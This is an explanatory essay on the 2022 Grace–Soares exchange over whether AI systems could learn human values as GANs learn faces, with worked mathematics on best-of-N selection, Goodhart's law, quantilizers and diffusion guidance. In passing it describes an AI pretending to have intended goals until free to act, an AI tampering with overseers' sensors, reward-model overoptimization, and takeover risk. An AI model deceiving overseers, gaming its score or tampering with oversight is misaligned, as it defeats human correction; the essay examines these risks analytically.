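# Sampled and maximized faces as an analogy for learning human values

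## The 2022 exchange about generated faces and human values

Neural networks can produce photographs of people who do not exist, and most of these pictures are hard to tell from real ones. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping capable AI systems from doing serious harm, such faces have become an analogy for learning human values. The worry behind the analogy is that a machine far more capable than people, with goals of its own, could take control of the future, so its goals matter greatly, yet nobody can write down what humans value in a form that a machine could follow. Engineers might instead train a network on examples and let it learn human values as other networks have learned faces. The question is whether the learned version would be close enough.

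In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace suggested that learning human values might be like learning to generate faces. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) She published the essay on 31 August 2022 on the website of AI Impacts, the research group where she worked. In October it appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, replied there in one line that the image a network rates as most face-like does not look human.

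Both can be right about faces, because they had different operations, and even different networks, in mind. Their important disagreement is about which operation resembles a powerful AI acting on values it has learned.

### Making a face and scoring a face

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers. A color image 1,024 pixels on a side has about three million of them, giving the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel. Nearly every possible list produces an image that looks like static, and only a tiny fraction produce a face.

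The website This Person Does Not Exist, from which Grace took her examples, shows a new face when a visitor reloads it. A program draws a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, and feeds it to a generator, a network that turns random numbers into outputs resembling its training data. The generator uses the latent vector to compute all three million color values of an image, such as one of a woman of about forty with glasses and a slight smile. Different random numbers would have produced a different person. The generator doesn't take a picture as input or produce a rating.

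A discriminator takes in an image and outputs a number that estimates whether the image is a real training example or the product of a generator. Engineers train the two networks against each other. The discriminator gets better at distinguishing real photographs from generated ones, and the generator gets better at making images that the discriminator rates as real. Researchers call the pair a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The woman with glasses is the result of a long period of this training. The generator's earliest outputs were smears, which the discriminator rated low, and each correction moved the generator a little closer to producing faces.

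A classifier also takes in an image, and it gives a number for how well the image fits each of several categories, such as "face", "dog" or "teapot". A good classifier gives the picture of the woman a high number for "face". That number is a face score, which people in the debate call "face-ness" or "faciness". A discriminator trained only on photographs of faces also gives a face score of a sort, although strictly its number distinguishes those photographs from a particular generator's output.

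Sampling means drawing an output at random from a learned distribution, so that typical outputs are likely and odd ones rare. Each reload of the website draws a sample. Maximizing means searching for the input to which a scoring function gives the highest value. A program could start from the picture of the woman, adjust each of the three million numbers in whichever direction raises the face score, and repeat until the score stops rising, though this may be only a local peak. The picture need not keep looking like a woman. If z is the latent vector, G the generator and f the face score, then sampling draws z at random and returns G(z), while maximizing returns the image x for which f(x) is largest, without using G.

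### The claim that value is fragile

Grace was answering *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whose blog posts framed much early thinking about AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that unless a goal system inherits human morals reliably and in detail, the future it shapes "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky considered minds that have almost all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind without the idea that feelings should be about something real would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when there was no discovery and no friend. If the value of conscious experience were missing, the discoveries would be real but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought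 that several different omissions would each be fatal by itself, though not that every omission would be.

Yudkowsky argued that not every intelligent mind would dislike endless repetition, because human boredom is one particular product of evolution. In his view, most machines that maximize something would explore as long as exploring was useful, then keep repeating the best option they had found. He had also pointed out earlier that month, in *In Praise of Boredom*, that human boredom is quite subtle, since people do not want to get bored with breathing. A flat rule against repetition would therefore fail to capture it.

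### Grace's answer

Grace's essay lists gaps in the usual case for existential risk, and she uses the faces when discussing whether an AI's goals would be bad. She first argues that human values fill a region, rather than being a single point that an AI must hit exactly. People differ from each other, probably even after long reflection, and one person might reflect twice and reach different conclusions. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to some other human. The case for risk therefore has to show that training will leave errors too large to tolerate, not just that it will be imperfect.

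Grace calls the size of the error d. Training data are finite, so the learned function will not quite match the true one, though more data shrinks the gap. Training might also produce a system with entirely different goals that pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act, and d could then be arbitrarily large. Grace sets this possibility aside without refuting it. Based on what networks have learned so far, she thinks d is plausibly very small if engineers avoid that danger. She suggests that an AI that learned her values as well as networks have learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

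Grace notes that Yudkowsky's examples of fragility show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". They do not show that small errors spread across the whole would be as damaging, and those are the errors to expect from a system trained on a lot of data to imitate something. One could also call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose is not typical, but networks trained on faces do not leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, and a person who tries to list human values from memory may well leave out boredom. Grace guesses that in 2009 writing the list seemed closer to the plan, and that people "cached the takeaway" without revising it for deep learning.

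Grace shows eight faces from This Person Does Not Exist, chosen without cherry-picking, and all eight have noses. She admits she once saw a face on the site made of "neon green goo", and guesses that anyone who cared could get the rate of such failures quite low. The eight pictures are weak evidence about that rate, because even if nearly a third of all generated faces were botched, eight good ones in a row would still turn up about one time in twenty. Her remark that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen is stronger evidence, though it is an impression and she gives no count.

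She adds that she cannot describe a small difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether a slightly different concept of justice would be, or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy. This is a fair challenge to the other side, and it shows that she has in mind errors that stay small wherever the learned values are applied. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, later restated fragility to cover small differences, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to diverge in ways that matter once something optimizes for them extremely hard. This version depends on what extreme optimization does to a small error, so the noseless face is not relevant to it.

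### Soares's reply

Soares had addressed this point. Ronny Fernandez had asked him, Yudkowsky and a third person for their reactions to the essay, and the third person copied Soares's answer into the LessWrong comments. The answer had four parts, each a line or less, and the part about values read: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

The same commenter asked what this meant and relayed a second version from Soares. Soares had taken Grace to be claiming that AIs can figure out what a face is. He granted that, but added, "if you ask them for the faciest possible thing, it's not very human!facelike" (that is, face-like in the way human faces are). He said this was one of many objections, and that another was whether anyone could aim an AI at a human concept at all. He also thanked Grace for putting unpopular views on record and warned that he probably wouldn't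 manage more than a tweet.

The reply is very short, so the reader has to supply some of the argument. Suppose an agent has a learned score for how good a state of the world is. It considers many plans, estimates where each would lead, and carries out the one with the highest score. The score's accuracy in ordinary situations then matters much less than its accuracy for the highest-scoring possibilities, which may resemble nothing in the training data. A face score could be right about every photograph ever taken and still be highest for a picture that no person would call a face, in which case an agent maximizing that score would make that picture.

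Commenters on the LessWrong thread disagreed about what "faciest" meant. One who worked with such models took it to mean the face at the point of highest probability among a generator's random inputs. Setting every number in the latent vector to zero produces this face, which looks ordinary. Others replied that Soares meant the face that gets the highest score from a classifier or discriminator, since an agent with a goal would be using a score. Those who disagreed answered that nobody makes faces that way and asked why anyone should build an agent that way.

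Another objection was that the analogy compares two different kinds of function. Grace's faces come from a function that turns noise into pictures, whereas an agent that plans with values would need a function that turns states of the world into scores. Success in learning the first does not show that the second will stay accurate when something searches hard for the states it scores highest. A defender of Grace replied that she had claimed that learned models do not leave anything important out, not that face classifiers withstand a determined search. That is the better reading of her text, and the generated faces are real evidence for this narrower claim, though they do not show whether leaving nothing important out is sufficient.

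Nobody in this part of the thread searched for the image with the highest discriminator score. One participant predicted that it would look at least as strange as the output of DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that alters a picture to strengthen whatever a classifier detects in it, but noted that this was untested. Others replied more fully elsewhere. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) went through Grace's essay point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, and Alex Turner objected to the assumption that an agent would search for whatever maximizes its own score.

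### Smiling faces and a cleaning robot

Faces had long been part of this argument. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition more accurate than any human's, and no such system would mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person.

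Yudkowsky argued against this reply in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Telling two images apart is trivial, he wrote, since a program need only compare the pixels. Deciding which new images count as a "smile" is much harder, because the training examples do not settle it. If the examples are some smiles, marked positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, marked negative, then a rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts molecular smileys both fit every example, since none of the examples is a molecular smiley. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting all such images into smiles and non-smiles. The rule a machine learns depends on how it generalizes, but the correct rule depends on what people want, including wants that they have never had occasion to apply to molecular smileys.

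Networks have since become very good at this kind of sorting, and Hibbard's retort looks stronger now than it did in 2008 as far as recognizing photographs goes. But Yudkowsky made a second argument, near the end of the essay, that better recognition does not answer. Suppose the machine learns exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and mass-produce copies. The outcome is horrible even though the machine's concept is accurate, because a smile was only a sign of what Hibbard wanted. The molecular smiley is an early relative of Soares's faciest image, since it is easy to make and gets a high score but has none of the property the score was meant to track.

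An argument close to Grace's also appeared before hers. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) presented the views of Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The classic arguments rely on human preferences being too nuanced to state precisely. In the hosts' summary, Garfinkel replies that machine learning already produces behavior nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces and flying helicopters, and asks why it couldn't also produce systems that understand human preferences.

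In the interview, Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its designers write a reward for removing dust, the robot may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. Adding more code helps only a little, because nobody can spell out what counts as trash. Methods that let the robot learn from human feedback, or from watching a person clean, would help more. Garfinkel argues that until those methods work, there will be no cleaning robot anyone wants to deploy, so slow progress on giving a machine the right goals also slows progress on making it useful. He expects the two to advance together, rather than race each other as in the older arguments.

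His version is weaker than Grace's in one respect, because a system that recognizes faces is a classifier, the type of network whose top-scoring image Soares had in mind. A generator at least shows that a network can produce faces and not only rate them.

### What writers expected before deep learning

Grace's guess about a cached takeaway set off a long dispute on LessWrong over whether Yudkowsky and those around him had predicted that machines would fail to learn human values.

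One commenter said that they had, and pointed to the exchange with Hibbard, whose plan was to train a model of happiness and then install it as the goal of a more capable machine. Yudkowsky said the plan would fail. Another commenter found this reading baffling and wrote that, for ten years, the standard explanation had been that an AI will of course know what people care about but will not care about it itself. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had made the point in the title of a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

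Part of the trouble is that "learning human values" has two meanings. A superintelligent machine will presumably form an accurate picture of human values as it comes to understand the world, just as it will understand chemistry, and both camps agreed that this alone gives it no reason to act on them. Hibbard's plan requires a model of human values that is accurate early enough to serve as the machine's goal, before the machine is too capable for anyone to correct. Deep learning is relevant to this second meaning, and Grace's argument is best read as being about that.

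*Magical Categories*, from 2008, gives some support to both camps. Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe and shares human values, "is one of communication", of conveying categories such as "good" that no set of training examples can fully mark out. He expected this to be very hard, which sounds much like predicting that the machine will not care because it will not know. He also mocked the idea of producing a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing moves. One commenter said this had aged badly, since later programs learned chess by playing against themselves. But Yudkowsky also thought that disaster could follow even if the machine learned the category it was pointed at, as it does in the passage about permanent smiles.

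The defender in the thread eventually conceded that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AI systems of 2022 picked up fuzzy human concepts, but did not extend this concession to goodness. The defender argued that even a very smart human cannot fully state what people would value after long reflection, and that machines may well grasp it only after they are too powerful for anyone to change their goals. A face generator has an easier task, since the photographs already show what it has to learn.

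Several parts of Grace's analogy can be tested, but arguments about who predicted what will not settle whether it holds. Researchers can sample faces by the thousand and count how many come out wrong. They can also run the search Soares described, on artificial networks and even on brain cells that respond to faces, and look at the highest-scoring image. It is harder to find out whether an agent acting on a learned value behaves more like the website or the search, but developers have trained many systems to score as highly as possible, and there are records of what those systems did.

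## Why maximizing a learned score can fail when sampling does not

Part of the disagreement between Grace and Soares is mathematical and can be worked through without any agents. Suppose every possible output x has a true value v(x), which is what people want, and a learned score s(x), which a trained network computes in its place. If the two are close but not identical, how much true value is lost by picking the output with the highest score depends on what "close" means.

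### A small error everywhere

Assume first that the score is never off by more than some small number ε, on any output at all. Let b be the output with the highest true value and w the output with the highest score. Then

v(w) ≥ s(w) − ε ≥ s(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε.

The first step holds because w's score exceeds its true value by at most ε, the second because w has the top score, and the third because b's score falls short of its true value by at most ε. So the maximizer loses at most 2ε. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a perfect image and an image of quality 0.98 might both score 0.99. Picking the second loses 0.02, which is the largest possible loss.

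This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, so it holds however hard anyone searches. That supports Grace's argument. Her example of an error is putting a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy. If neither quantity can grow without limit, the error is of this kind, and even extreme optimization would do little damage.

Training, however, adjusts a network to reduce the average error on a set of examples, and tests then measure the average error on fresh examples from the same source. If the average error is 0.001, the network can be off by more than 0.1 on at most one such input in a hundred, since otherwise the average would be higher. That is enough for someone who draws a single typical output. But the worst error could still be any size. If the network is off by 10 on an input that turns up once in a million draws, that adds only 0.00001 to the average. An input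 that never turns up adds nothing, and almost none of the possible lists of three million color values will ever turn up in a collection of photographs.

Selection weakens the guarantee on average error in proportion to the number of outputs compared. Suppose a program draws N outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Any given kind of output is at most N times as likely to win as to come up in a single draw, so the winner's average error is at most N times the ordinary average. If the ordinary average is 0.00001, the average error for the best of 100 is at most 0.001. For the best of a million the limit is 10, which is useless when quality runs from 0 to 1.

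### One bad image in a million

Suppose ordinary images have a score equal to their quality, and their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One image in a million is an adversarial input, which gets a high score without having the quality the score is meant to measure. Its score is 10 and its quality is 0. The score still looks excellent by the usual tests, because its correlation with quality is 0.9994 and a tester who checks ten thousand random images has a 99% chance of seeing no errors.

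The chance that at least one error turns up in N draws, and therefore wins, is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| Images drawn | Chance that the winner is an error | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6.7 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | under 0.0001 |

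Picking the highest-scoring image from a set of random draws helps a great deal at first. Quality peaks at about a thousand draws, and by about 700,000 the chosen image is on average worse than a single random one. The score keeps rising throughout, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress. A search over every possible image is certain to return an error.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general form of this example. Rank all outputs by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let q(u) be the average true value at rank u. The average true value of the best of N is then

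∫₀¹ q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near the top rank. At N = 64, about half of the weight is in the top 1% of scores, so selecting by a score can give a bad result even if the score ranks nearly everything correctly. More selection can do harm only if q(u) decreases somewhere. In the example, q(u) rises steadily to 1, then drops to 0 in the last millionth of the ranks.

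Gui and colleagues also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true values. The defect therefore has almost no noticeable effect until N is around 1/δ. For the same reason, a test on a finite pool of outputs cannot certify a search larger than the pool.

### The optimizer's curse and extremal Goodhart

The errors in that example are bizarre, but selection also favors ordinary errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest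 estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer on LessWrong.

The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave the first as 0.22.

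Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still make sense even if the result tends to disappoint. With true values one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, while a random choice would find it 33% of the time. But choosing the highest estimate can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on the LessWrong explainer imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have random errors of up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Someone who chooses the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins instead of the roughly 50 in the reliably labeled box.

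Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how values and errors are distributed, then choosing. This lowers the unreliable high estimates. It would completely fix the one-in-a-million example, since someone who knew that ordinary images never score above 1 would reject every score of 10. But it requires knowing how the errors behave where the search ends up, and training examples from elsewhere may not reveal this.

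Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In regressional Goodhart, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the measure partly selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the range where people have observed both but stops tracking it at extreme values. This can happen because the relationship was an approximation that gets worse further out, or because different causes operate there. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a person whose extreme height comes from a growth disorder may have trouble running.

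*Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!") and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. It also says that sampling typical outputs avoids the extremal problem, while optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. Soares's objection to the faces fits this description.

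Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of value that he has seen. If the link between learned and true value breaks down completely at the extremes, the future with the highest learned value should be worth no more than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing. But he adds that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the link would break down.

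### Thin and heavy tails

Some theorems published since 2024 partly answer this. They treat the score as the true value plus an error, and much depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law. The bell curve has a thin tail.

An image of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to score at least 10, while an image of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the better image is about 15,000 times as likely to score that high, so a score of 10 is excellent evidence of quality. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the better image is only 1.37 times as likely to score that high. At a score of 100, its advantage shrinks to 3%, and the score is almost no evidence of quality.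 With an exponential tail, the advantage is the same at every score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results of this kind for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error's tail is thinner than exponential and true value has no upper limit, demanding ever higher scores raises the average true value without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average falls back to what it would be without selection. Gui and colleagues cover the case where true value has a maximum. The winner's true value approaches that maximum under bell-curve errors, levels off below it under exponential tails, and returns to the average under heavy tails.

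The fall in quality can come early or very late. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed a case where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, quality rises, then drops back to the average. They estimate that a score with a 0.99 correlation to quality can safely be used to select the top 14% but no smaller group, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds depend on the shape of the error. In the one-in-a-million example, the same formula gives a cutoff of about the top 3%, but stricter selection keeps improving quality until about the top 0.1%. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, most of the heavy-tailed errors caused a downturn within 512 draws. With the mildest of them, quality was still improving at 512 draws, although the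 theorem guarantees an eventual fall.

The harm from falling back to average quality depends on where the search draws its candidates. A typical output of a good face generator is a good face, so if scoring errors were independent of quality, even a search badly misdirected by those errors would end with an ordinary face. A typical list of pixel values looks like static, so a search over all possible images could end with static.

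Independence is a strong assumption, though, and without it thin tails no longer guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a bell curve around 0, and the score is exactly right except for middling outputs, where it has a large bell-curve error. The highest scores then come from middling outputs, and selection ends up no better than random. Selection can also end up worse than random. Gui and colleagues prove that if the spread of a bell-curve error depends on the true value, selection converges on whatever true value has the largest spread, even if that value is bad. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

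Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, both following bell curves. Picking the top-scoring answer then works better at first, but its accuracy eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

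N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With means 1 apart and standard deviations 0.25 apart, this is about 3,000 draws. If the standard deviations are only 0.2 apart, it is about 270,000. The early trend depends on whether a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one, but the eventual trend depends on the tails of the score distributions, so early success is poor evidence of later success. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or steady decline.

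El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a score whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where true value is lower. Maximizing this score makes the expected true value infinitely bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that dependence between error and true value can also be harmless. When the two jointly follow a bell curve and value varies more than error does, selection raises true value without limit, whether the correlation is positive or negative. In a second case, heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where true value is lowest, and selection drives true value to its minimum. Making the tail somewhat lighter even makes true value fall faster.

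How well maximizing works therefore depends heavily on whether the largest errors fall on bad outputs. In the one-in-a-million example they all do, so the maximizer picks an output of quality 0 rather than the average of 0.5.

The evidence about real learned scores is indirect. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores that two open reward models, networks trained to rate a language model's answers, gave to thousands of texts, and found mostly thin tails. Thin-tailed, independent errors should never make quality fall, but experiments such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) have measured such falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on true value. They could not rule out heavy tails at more extreme scores, since there are more than 10^2000 possible texts of the length they searched.

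### When a rare error is affordable

Sampling produces rare errors too. A program that draws a million images from the example and uses them all has a 63% chance of including at least one error, the same as the chance that the best of a million is an error. But the sampler typically has one or two bad images among a million, whereas the maximizer discards all the ordinary images and keeps a bad one.

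In a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, Ege Erdil objected to Grace's analogy on the grounds that rare bad outputs can matter more for decisions than for faces. He guessed that a million faces from This Person Does Not Exist would include one or two that looked very unrealistic, which would harm nobody. But if a single decision could cause a catastrophe, good average performance does not limit the harm. The objection also applies to an AI that only samples its actions from a well-learned distribution, because it could still, very occasionally, draw a disastrous one.

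The reply is that when stakes are low, people can find errors and correct them. Erdil accepted this, and credited the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. When an image model makes a bad picture, its developers can add the failure to the training data to improve the model. As long as nothing yet depends on the outputs, maximizing the score can even help find errors efficiently. In the example, a tester would have to look through about a million random images to find one error, but the ten highest-scoring images out of ten million would nearly all be errors.

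This correction only works if somebody can recognize the error. Fernandez pointed out that people can judge a picture of a face almost flawlessly but cannot judge every action an AI takes in the world. For instance, if an AI tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on, everything might look fine to them. The correction also has to come before the damage is irreversible.

Correcting the errors found in ordinary use makes errors rarer, which is enough for sampling when stakes are low but only delays failure when maximizing. If the errors in the example became a thousand times rarer, best-of-N would start failing at around a billion draws instead of a million. A program that adjusts the pixels directly to raise the score doesn't rely on lucky draws, so it might reach one of the remaining errors much sooner.

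## Methods that lie between sampling and maximizing

Best-of-N lies between sampling and maximizing, since N = 1 draws a single typical output and a very large N comes close to a full search. Several other methods have a setting that moves them between the two, including methods used in many image generators and in some programs that plan a robot's movements. Part of the 2022 argument was about where in this range a capable agent would fall.

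### Weighting typical outputs by their scores

One standard method draws each output x with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(s(x)/β),

where p is the learned distribution, s the learned score and β a positive number that someone chooses. When β is very large, s(x)/β is near 0 for every output, so the exponential is near 1 and the method simply samples from p. As β shrinks, a given lead in score multiplies an output's chances by a larger and larger factor. Near β = 0 the method almost always returns the highest-scoring output to which p gives any probability at all.

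The weighted distribution is the best possible compromise in the sense that it has the highest average score among all distributions with a given KL divergence from p (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model aims at the same distribution. But the theorem concerns the score rather than the true value that people care about.

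In the one-in-a-million example at β = 1, an ordinary image scores at most 1 and gets a weight of at most 2.7, while an error scores 10 and gets a weight of e^10, or about 22,000. Errors then make up about 1.3% of outputs. At β = 0.5, the weight of an error rises to e^20, or about 485 million, and errors make up about 99% of outputs. No setting of β raises average quality above 0.58, compared with 0.50 for plain sampling, because any β low enough to clearly favor good ordinary images over poor ones favors errors far more.

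### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. It uses the ranking of its options but not the size of their scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests a base distribution in which each action has the probability that a human would take it. The agent is then a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

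In the example, errors make up one millionth of all images, and all of them fall in the top 1%. They therefore make up 0.01% of what a quantilizer with q = 1% returns.

| Method | Share of errors | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| Weighting, β = 2 | 0.01% | 0.54 |
| Weighting, β = 1 | 1.3% | 0.57 |
| Weighting, β = 0.5 | 99% | 0.004 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.001% | 0.95 |
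| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 0.01% | 0.995 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Maximizing | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer does much better than the weighting because, once an image is in the top 1%, a score of 10 gives it no advantage over a score of 0.995. The quantilizer still fails if q is too small, because if q is one in a million, it chooses only among errors.

A quantilizer also comes with a guarantee that holds even if the score is bad. It takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm, by any measure, is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, or 100 times for q = 1%. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep to such a limit. *Embedded Agency* compares the guarantee to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe even if no apple has been inspected,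 but someone who relies on a misleading sign of quality may choose the rotten one.

*Embedded Agency* then raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. Multiplying the risk of disaster by at most 100 is reassuring if disasters occur once in a billion decisions under the base distribution, but not if they occur once in a thousand. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row and the agent quantilizes each one separately at 1%, the sequence can become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

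The right setting for each of these methods depends on errors that nobody has seen yet. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point past which more selection distorts a model's output without improving its true value. The paper studies best-of-N and two softer versions of it, one that picks among the N outputs partly at random and one that randomizes N itself. If true value rises to a single peak and then falls, the threshold is tractable to find, but only for someone who can measure true value.

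### How guidance steers an image generator

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, engineers add random noise to photographs, and a network learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. To make a new image, a program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean image behind it, moves a little way toward that estimate, and repeats. The ideal estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. At first this average is a blur, but as the noise decreases, fewer images remain possible, and the result settles on one of them. This is sampling, because different starting noise leads to a different picture.

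Guidance adds a score for how well the image fits a description. In the older version, a classifier provides the score, and each step pushes the image in the direction that raises it. The usual version now, classifier-free guidance, runs the network once with the description, giving estimate A, and once without it, giving estimate B. The program then exaggerates the difference by moving toward A + k(A − B), where k is the strength of the guidance. At k = 0, the program samples ordinary images for that description.

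This has the same form as the weighted distribution. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) treats the score as the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability with the description and its probability without it, which makes β equal to 1/k. The paper proves that no other way of drawing images from the same model gets a better fit to the description for the same departure from the model's ordinary images. At strength k, a small further gain in fit requires k times as much further departure, with both measured in units of log probability. Moderate guidance often makes pictures look better despite this departure, which is why nearly everyone uses it.

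Very strong guidance produces garish colors, unnatural details and much less variety. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, also lists washed-out textures, drifting brightness, and cases where guiding one attribute disrupts others. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace the garish colors to a build-up of redundant signal in the broad, slowly varying parts of the image. Engineers can reduce the damage by clipping extreme values or by limiting the strength of guidance at some stages.

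Some of this damage arises because guidance does not produce the weighted distribution it is meant to, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved for two common sampling procedures in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. Guidance instead alternates between removing noise and sharpening. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) showed that in simple mathematical cases, stronger guidance crowds the outputs toward the edge of the region where real examples lie. If the network's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes the outputs out of that region. In these cases, the strongest guidance has the problem that Soares described, even though the system is a good sampler at the lowest setting.

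### The dispute over planning by diffusion

Grace's faces came from a GAN, and in their recorded conversation Fernandez and Erdil discussed how GAN training can go wrong. If engineers stop updating the discriminator but keep training the generator to fool it, the generator eventually finds a defect in the discriminator. A commenter asked why anyone would do that, and argued that diffusion models don't have this problem. In the commenter's view, more computing power for training makes their images more realistic, and more computing power for drawing samples never turns sampling into a search for the most face-like picture. Too much guidance does produce bizarre images, but the commenter compared this to creating a great AI and then crippling it on purpose.

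An agent could plan in the same way. A diffusion planner starts from a random sequence of states and actions and removes noise until the sequence looks realistic, while a second network steers it toward good results. The commenter thought that the equivalent of a grotesque face would be an unrealistic plan, which would fail without hurting anyone. The dangerous failure would be more like a realistic picture of a corpse when the user had asked for a happy person. This would happen if a powerful generator of plans were paired with a judging network too weak to tell good outcomes from bad. The commenter proposed to keep retraining the judging network as the generator improves, and to test the whole system in simulation. There was some reason for hope, because judging plans may be easier than making them. Networks could recognize images better than people long before they could make realistic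 ones.

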